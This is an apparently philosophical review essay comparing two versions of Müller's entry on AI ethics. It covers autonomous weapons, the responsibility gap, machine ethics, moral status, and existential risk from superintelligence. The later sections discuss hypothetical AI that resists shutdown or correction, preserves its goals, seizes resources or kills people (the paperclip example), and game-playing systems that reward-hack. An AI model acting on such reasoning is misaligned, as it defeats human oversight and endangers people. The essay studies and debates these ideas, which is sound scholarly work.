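Both versions give three main objections to weapons that select and attack targets on their own: they support extrajudicial killings, they take responsibility away from humans, and they make wars or killings more likely. Müller does not find these objections very convincing. He agrees that a state has less reason to hold back when it can kill without risking its own soldiers, but remote-controlled drones already made that possible. He thinks some of the campaigners' cases show only that weapons kill. He also doubts that culprits will be harder to find, because armies can keep digital records. He worries more about criminals and other non-state groups.

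The main argument for autonomous weapons is that they might kill fewer civilians and commit fewer war crimes. A soldier who has just lost a friend may shoot prisoners, but a machine that follows its targeting rules will not. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to use proportionate force. Müller treats this as a largely technical matter and holds that armies should not build or use weapons that break these laws. His approach works fairly well for telling a warship from a ferry but less well for proportionality, because deciding how many civilian deaths a military gain can justify requires moral judgment.

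The 2026 version includes two claims about current practice that need checking. One is that, officially at least, there are still always "humans in the loop". American policy does not require this. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and a commander may exercise that judgment by launching a weapon that then picks its own targets.

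The other claim is that a total ban "now seems off the cards". When the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be legally binding.

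So Müller is right about this forum. Supporters could still write a treaty elsewhere, as states did with the 1997 Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel mines, though it would not bind countries that refused to join. Müller's remark also doesn't cover a binding treaty that bans only some autonomous weapons, which remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called for "meaningful human control" during the conference, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Since 2021 it has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and regulate the rest.

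### The responsibility gap

Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but none that could justify the killing. A human pilot would be on trial for a war crime. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should be on trial here, and argues as follows:

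1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths. Otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin, and courts cannot prosecute war crimes.
2. The programmers are not responsible. They may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and a machine that learns from experience will do things they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
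3. The commander is not responsible either. An officer who fires artillery accepts that a shell may go astray, but this weapon chooses its own targets, and it would be unfair to punish him for a choice he didn't control.
4. Nor is the machine, because responsibility only makes sense where punishment does, and punishment requires a being that can suffer. A machine that could suffer in the right way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human.
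5. Since nobody is responsible, it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow applies this to machines somewhere between a tool and a person, not to the weapons of 2007, which he considers similar to artillery. He compares these machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to be held responsible for what they do.

Sparrow's first premise rests partly on respect for the enemy, and he later made disrespect a separate objection to autonomous weapons. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that autonomous weapons are no more disrespectful than weapons that armies widely accept. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts landmines, but Sparrow had already condemned anti-personnel mines in 2007 because nobody decides whom they kill.

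An obvious way to close the gap is to keep humans in control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whom Müller cites in both versions, argue that meaningful human control requires more than a person pressing a button. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people in charge, and at least one person must understand it well enough to answer for what it does. Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval for every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubts that this will last, because waiting for approval slows a weapon down and an enemy can jam the radio link. Even while humans still approve attacks, a pilot may fire because an AI system has wrongly marked a plane as hostile, and it is then unclear how far the pilot is responsible.

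Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, where a person of high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. This is fairer to the officer, who has agreed to it, and would give the victims' families someone to hold to account. But it resembles insurance more than blame, since signing a document does not make the officer guilty of a massacre he neither ordered nor foresaw.

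Others deny that there is a responsibility gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's half-autonomous machine is incoherent, because either the machine really decides, and is responsible, or its "decisions" are those of the people behind it. But a six-year-old really decides things without being fully responsible for them, so the middle ground doesn't seem incoherent. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could be blameworthy.

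Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, accept the middle ground but deny that it creates a gap in war. Perhaps nobody is fully responsible when two ten-year-olds commit a murder that their parents could not have foreseen. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is clearly responsible for their killings, because he gave weapons to people who lacked the competence to use them properly. Anyone who deploys a half-competent robot is responsible for its killings for the same reason.

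This seems to defeat Sparrow's third premise wherever the danger was foreseeable. For failures that remain after every reasonable precaution, Simpson and Müller use the idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system ought to have. If a bridge collapses after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, people may die without anyone being to blame, because the resources needed to make the bridge stronger could do more good elsewhere. Likewise, a weapon could in principle attack one civilian for every hundred combatants without anyone being to blame. The moral question would then be whether the risk is fair.

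To test this, they compare policies for 20 million people who each start with a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, which means 40 expected deaths. The first two policies come from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk to each person afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
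| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it is unfair because it makes a million people's risk five times as high for the sake of the rest. Under G everyone gains, though unequally, so it is acceptable if H is not available. Simpson and Müller think killer robots can be like G, because the country that owns them takes its soldiers out of danger and enemy civilians also become safer, though not as safe as those soldiers. The robots are permissible only if the civilians' risk of unjust death is lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as technology allows.

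It is unclear whether *r*₂ would be lower, and the comparison has to include how often wars happen. If robots halved the danger to civilians in each war but made wars three times as common, civilians would be 50% worse off. In both versions of the entry, Müller reports that the real issue "may well be the distribution of risk", but he leaves out the two conditions, which makes the claim sound much more permissive than it is.

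The shift from blame to risk seems right for malfunctions but fits Sparrow's own example poorly, because a tolerance level for deliberate massacres would be absurd. The comparison with Kony answers that example better. In 2026 Müller cites several more sceptics about the responsibility gap, and leaves open whether AI really challenges how we assign responsibility or only causes temporary confusion.

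### Machine ethics

Machine ethics treats the machine as the one whose conduct is in question. Both versions use a scheme by the philosopher James Moor, who distinguished four kinds of agent in 2006:

- Ethical impact agents have morally important effects. Moor's example is robot jockeys, which replaced boys in camel races.
- Implicit ethical agents have good conduct built into their design, like a safe autopilot.
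- Explicit ethical agents work with moral considerations themselves, for instance by using formal methods to estimate utility.
- Full ethical agents make moral judgments and can reasonably justify them, as an average adult does.

In the 2020 version, Müller doubts that there is a consistent notion of machine ethics. If a safe autopilot counts as ethical, a machine can "have an ethics" without any reflection, and hardly anyone would call that an ethics. If the machine must be a moral agent in a substantial sense, machine ethics may describe nothing that currently exists. In the 2026 version, he answers that the weak notion, which covers the autopilot, is the ethics of design, or how people should build things. The more demanding notion, which requires moral agency, leads back to the question of what a moral agent is.

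This classification works well for robot jockeys and autopilots, but less well for language models. Some of these models learn from written statements of values, such as Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models. Such a model is at least an implicit ethical agent, because its training makes it refuse certain harmful requests. It also seems to be an explicit one, because if a woman asks whether to tell her dying father about a family secret, it can set out the considerations, weigh them and give advice that no designer wrote. Although the designers chose the values, someone still has to judge whether the advice is good.

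Whether a language model really weighs anything is in dispute. An engineer using formal methods can check how the result came about, but a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. If they aren't, only the model's text is explicitly ethical.

Moor defines a full agent by its competence, and the best models come close to meeting that definition. Müller cites a 2023 study by Christian Terwiesch and colleagues in which people saw no significant difference in value between ethical advice from a human and from an early model. In 2026 he requires more than competence of a full moral agent, which must also know about the world, be able to act in it, act on reasons, and be capable of joy or suffering. He is tempted to say that current AI has preferences but no real values, since it cannot reflect on its values or change them. He also reports an argument that language models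 are not moral agents because there is no individual agent, they do not generate their own norms, and their interactions do not shape them.

The claim about reflection is doubtful, because a model can criticise its own written principles when a user asks. The claim about change is stronger, because such criticism normally has no lasting effect unless the company retrains the model, and the company could also train it towards the opposite values. The 2020 version makes a similar point about robots, which people can easily modify to follow unethical rules. But humans don't choose their upbringing either, so a machine can't be disqualified just because its values came from outside.

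### Moral status and legal personhood

A moral agent has obligations, and a moral patient is a being to which agents have obligations. A dog is only a patient, because people shouldn't torture it but it does nothing wrong by stealing a sausage. On the standard view, AI systems are neither agents nor patients. Müller wrote in 2026 that this view has "come under pressure".

David Gunkel argues that we should take robot rights seriously. Coeckelbergh proposes a "relational turn": if people already relate to robots as though they had rights, it may be pointless to ask whether they really have them. Müller questions how far this view can go, because people have rights even in a slave-owning society that relates to them as property. If their status depended on how others treated them, the owners could not be wrong about it. Joanna Bryson thinks robots could have rights but insists that they should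 not. She argues that because people design and own robots, they should avoid building any they would have obligations to.

Müller sees a trend towards the view that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is at least necessary for moral status. If so, a chatbot that feels nothing has no moral status, however attached its users are to it. But nobody has an agreed test for sentience in machines. Some authors therefore want a moratorium on research that might create artificial consciousness, because it could create suffering.

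*The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle* argues against treating a machine as a moral patient whenever there is doubt, because in the short term people are more likely to grant AI too much status than too little. Some users have already developed delusions around chatbots, and attachment to AI can divert care from beings that clearly need it. The article adds that people have other reasons not to abuse AI, such as concern for their own character. These are good points about users, but the more likely mistake isn't necessarily the worse one. If a company ran millions of copies of a system that could suffer, it would not help much if users treated the system well.

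Legal personhood does not require moral status. Companies are legal persons although they feel nothing, and a state could likewise let a robot own money and pay damages. The European Parliament considered giving robots legal personhood to deal with civil liability. Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, called the idea "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome", partly because manufacturers could use a robot with no assets to avoid liability. Müller writes in both versions of the entry that only natural persons can be criminally liable, which is wrong in many countries. In 2012, for example, a BP company pleaded guilty to manslaughter in the United States over the deaths of eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig.

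## Superintelligence and existential risk

Care robots, driverless cars and chatbots already exist. In the 2026 version, Müller also covers "long-term" AI ethics, which asks whether future systems could cause problems so serious that they deserve attention now. The classic argument that they could has two steps:

1. AI will surpass human intelligence, and from that point, the "singularity", its development will be out of human control and hard to predict.
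2. After that, terrible consequences are significantly likely, including the extinction of the human species. Philosophers call this an existential risk.

Some people accept only the first step. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects life after the singularity to be wonderful, and Müller counts Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as an optimist too. That classification is odd, because in 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25%. Müller's pessimists are Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades.

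### How fast could AI improve?

The first step goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that was better than every human at every intellectual activity could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

Kurzweil added a timetable. Computing power had doubled about every two years since 1970, and in 1999 he predicted that supercomputers would match the brain's capacity by 2010, that people could upload their minds by 2030, and that the singularity would come by 2045. Müller sees obvious weaknesses in equating intelligence with processing power, but agrees that people underestimate exponential growth. He offers a test: if your first step is one metre long and every step is twice as long as the last, how far do you get in 30 steps?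 The answer is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁹ = 2³⁰ − 1 metres,

or about 1.07 million kilometres. That is 2.8 times the distance to the Moon, so the 2020 version is right to say "almost 3 times". The 2026 version says only "to" the Moon, which the walker actually passes during the 29th step.

The test shows how quickly doubling produces large numbers, but not that anything real will keep doubling. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead.

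Later versions of the argument concern intelligence and not computing power. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that more intelligent systems are always proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improving a system by how hard it is to improve:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

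In his example, human effort alone would double a system's intelligence every 18 months. Then the system begins to contribute as much as the humans do, and its contribution grows with its intelligence. If *I* is its intelligence relative to that moment, the example amounts to

d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*)*I*, where *k* = (ln 2)/18 per month.

In the brackets, the 1 represents the humans' constant effort and the *I* represents the system's own effort. The last *I* represents the assumption that improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Nobody expects intelligence to become literally infinite, but the example shows how strongly its growth depends on the assumption that progress gets easier.

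Thorstad thinks the evidence is against an intelligence explosion. Good ideas usually become harder to find, and by 2014 it took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep computer chips improving at the same pace. He adds that bottlenecks limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole is only ten times faster. Chips also face physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide. And exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings and in tasks such as weather prediction. Thorstad concludes that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't provided the evidence for it.

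Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt an explosion within days. The point about chess is weaker, because ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Progress can also accelerate as problems get harder, if each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires. Nobody knows whether improvements would add that much, and Thorstad's historical examples can't settle the question because the researchers in them were human.

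Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, reply that a weaker hypothesis about rapid progress is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. Thorstad welcomes arguments that don't need an intelligence explosion, but says their defenders have more to prove. They must explain how an AI without godlike powers could destroy humanity, when even a deliberate attempt to do so with every existing nuclear weapon would probably fail.

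### What experts have predicted

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts: participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly human abilities in every area), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI researchers. Only 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied (31%). They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Among the 29 respondents from the most-cited group, the medians for a 50% and 90% chance were 2050 and 2070. The sample was hardly neutral, because the largest group of respondents came from the AGI conferences, which mostly attract people who think such machines are possible.

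Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in late 2023, published in 2024. They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. But the date for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 2116, so the forecast depended heavily on how the question was worded.

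In 2026, Müller cites the two surveys to show that estimates have changed. The headline dates, 2040 and 2047, don't show that, partly because Grace's team used a stricter standard. The team's own last two surveys are better evidence, because the estimated date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier in only a year.

Many forecasts from late 2026 are far shorter, though they still vary widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, mainly because the group estimates that AI is already speeding up one company's research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should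 do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Müller writes in the 2026 version that it "does not really matter" whether a catastrophe comes in 3 years, 30 or 3000 (in 2020 the numbers were 30, 300 and 3000). The date may not affect how bad extinction would be, but it greatly affects what people should do now. Thorstad points out that safety research on today's systems may be useless for very different ones, and that later generations may be richer and better informed. These are reasons to leave the work to later generations if the danger is distant, but not if it is 3 years away.

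### Why would a superintelligence be dangerous?

Suppose a company tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that it could make more if it had more metal, energy and money, and if nobody could switch it off. It then kills people without any hostility, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain useful atoms.

Bostrom's example relies on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system's only goal could be to make paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals share many subgoals, such as survival and gaining resources. A system whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi would also need computers and electricity. In the Kantian tradition, by contrast, more rational beings better understand what is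 right and are better able to do it. If that is true of machines, a superintelligence might be kinder than we are.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the argument for this risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligence will escape human control concerns *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They accept each claim in its own sense, but the conclusion does not follow from the two claims read this way.

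Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If intelligence is general, the orthogonality thesis looks false, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a more intelligent being should be able to do the same. If intelligence is only instrumental, the loss of control looks doubtful. Chess programs are already superhuman at chess, but they have no information about anything outside the game. To become dangerous, a program would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can realise this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning.

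Müller and Cannon consider two further replies. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. In that case, people who warn about extinction can only say that it is bad according to their own values, and none of them has defended such a view. The second is that the machine would see what is right but not be motivated to do it. They think this is possible but needs a separate argument.

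It seems to me that the orthogonality thesis meant the second of these all along, and Dung argues this well in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*.

The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and it is compatible with a superintelligence being excellent at moral reasoning. Such a system could write first-rate ethics papers and still have making paperclips as its only final goal.

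Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why reflection need not change a paperclip-maximizing AI's goal. The AI can judge whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal only by the number of paperclips that would result, and by that standard it should nearly always keep its goal. It should give up the goal if, for example, a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised a huge number of them if it did. Häggström also argues that all intelligence is instrumental. One of Müller and Cannon's examples supports him. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier and general intelligence to an army general, who may give up a battle to win the war. But the general still wants to win the war, so she has changed only her means.

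Häggström admits that his argument would fail if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He doubts that all three are true. Dung thinks even the third would do little to reduce the risk. Philosophers who hold that moral judgments necessarily motivate usually say that someone who is unmoved isn't making a genuine moral judgment. On that view, a machine could still turn people into paperclips while saying "killing is wrong", and its statement would just be insincere.

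These replies defeat the charge that the argument is invalid, but they show only that a superintelligence *could* have terrible goals. How likely that is depends on how people build it. Dung points out that engineers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, and that game-playing systems have circled endlessly because doing so earned points. He leaves open whether the same holds for the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, so in practice they differ less from their critics than it first seems. The 2026 version mentions Müller and Cannon's objection and Dung's defence of orthogonality in one sentence, but doesn't explain why Dung disagrees and leaves out Häggström's reply.

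Instrumental convergence is easier to doubt. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, a system whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to take over the world first, since that would delay the milk.

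Gallow then uses decision theory to work out what a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and keep more choices open for later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources, and concludes that his results "at best weakly support" Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. The 2026 version cites Gallow where it defines instrumental convergence, but doesn't mention that he disputes it.

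The second tendency matters most here, because Häggström and Dung both rely on it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes it on the ground that an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal, and so isn't failing to pursue it. This seems right about the agent after the change, but beforehand a paperclip maximiser can foresee that changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips, which gives it a reason to keep the goal. Random desires are also an artificial assumption, since companies train their systems for particular purposes. Gallow himself calls for less speculation and more empirical work.

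### Control and alignment

The "control problem" is how humans could remain in control of a superintelligent system. Müller thinks this would be very difficult once the system was in use, even if it only answered questions, because its answers could still influence people. If it also tended to preserve its goals, it would have reason to resist correction. The discussion has therefore mostly turned to alignment, which means giving a system the right values during design. If those values stay stable, nobody needs to control the system afterwards. Its tendency to preserve its goals would then help keep those values in place.

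But designers have to get the values right. In the 2020 version, Müller compares the problem to that of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly that. Learning values from behaviour is also difficult. If a man keeps smoking although he wishes he could stop, a machine learning from his behaviour might infer that he values cigarettes. Even with perfect engineering, someone would still have to decide whose values to use.

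### Could the sceptics be wrong?

In 2020 Müller asked whether the singularity was just a "myth" that had little to do with AI research. He also criticised Kurzweil and Bostrom for seeming to assume that all intelligent agents can be ranked on a single scale. The 2026 version drops this criticism and says that the discussion has "moved to the mainstream", with major AI companies now talking about avoiding existential risk. The discussion has become mainstream, but that isn't evidence that the risk is real, and companies may benefit from making their products sound powerful. The old criticism was fair, though it doesn't defeat the argument. An AI wouldn't need to be better than humans at everything if it was better at designing AI, or at whatever it takes to overpower people.

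Müller now also reports a challenge to the sceptics from *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2025), which describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humans might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or we might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. In Müller's summary, people who dismiss the risk are telling stories as speculative as the ones told by people who warn about it.

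This is a useful challenge to anyone who is certain that nothing will happen. But humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true. If each has an even chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of extinction is one in sixteen, or about 6%. That is a horrifying risk, but survival is much more likely. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) points out that the approach starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways out. A sceptic can reject that starting point, and Cappelen and colleagues grant that the force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation.

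The four stories may also leave out slower dangers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with a gradual build-up of harms that weakens political and economic systems until some event makes them collapse. Disabling one rogue system wouldn't prevent such a collapse.

In both versions of the entry, Müller argues that sceptics about existential risk might be wrong, so discussing it can be justified even if its probability is very low. He ends the 2026 discussion with this argument. It is enough to justify philosophers writing papers, which cost little and may reveal mistakes, but not banning AI research or moving money from malaria to AI safety. Anyone might be wrong about almost anything, so those decisions depend on how likely the danger is and what else the money could do.

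Some would answer that even a tiny probability is enough because the future is so valuable. Müller says discussions of existential risk are often "wedded" to a version of this view, which philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose a charity can either save a million people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing 10²⁰ future lives. The gamble has an expected value of 100 million lives, so a fanatic would take it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

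Fanaticism is hard to avoid, even though it sounds absurd. It seems reasonable to swap a guaranteed benefit for a 99% chance of one a thousand times larger, and then to swap again on the same terms. After 2,000 such swaps, the chance of getting anything is about two in a billion. Someone who rejects fanaticism has to refuse one of the swaps, although it looks just like the one before. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 partly with an argument of this kind, and others have since disputed it.

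Most warnings about AI don't depend on fanaticism, though. Häggström explicitly rejects it and puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%. Even a 5% chance that everyone alive today dies means 400 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. At those odds, the dispute is about whether the estimate is right, and fanaticism matters only for people who think the probability is tiny but still want it to decide what we do.

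Müller cites his own 2026 chapter on short-term and long-term AI ethics for the point that caution can also do harm. If a government delays a system that would have found a cure for a common cancer, people who could have lived will die. They are harder to identify than the victims of a system released too early.
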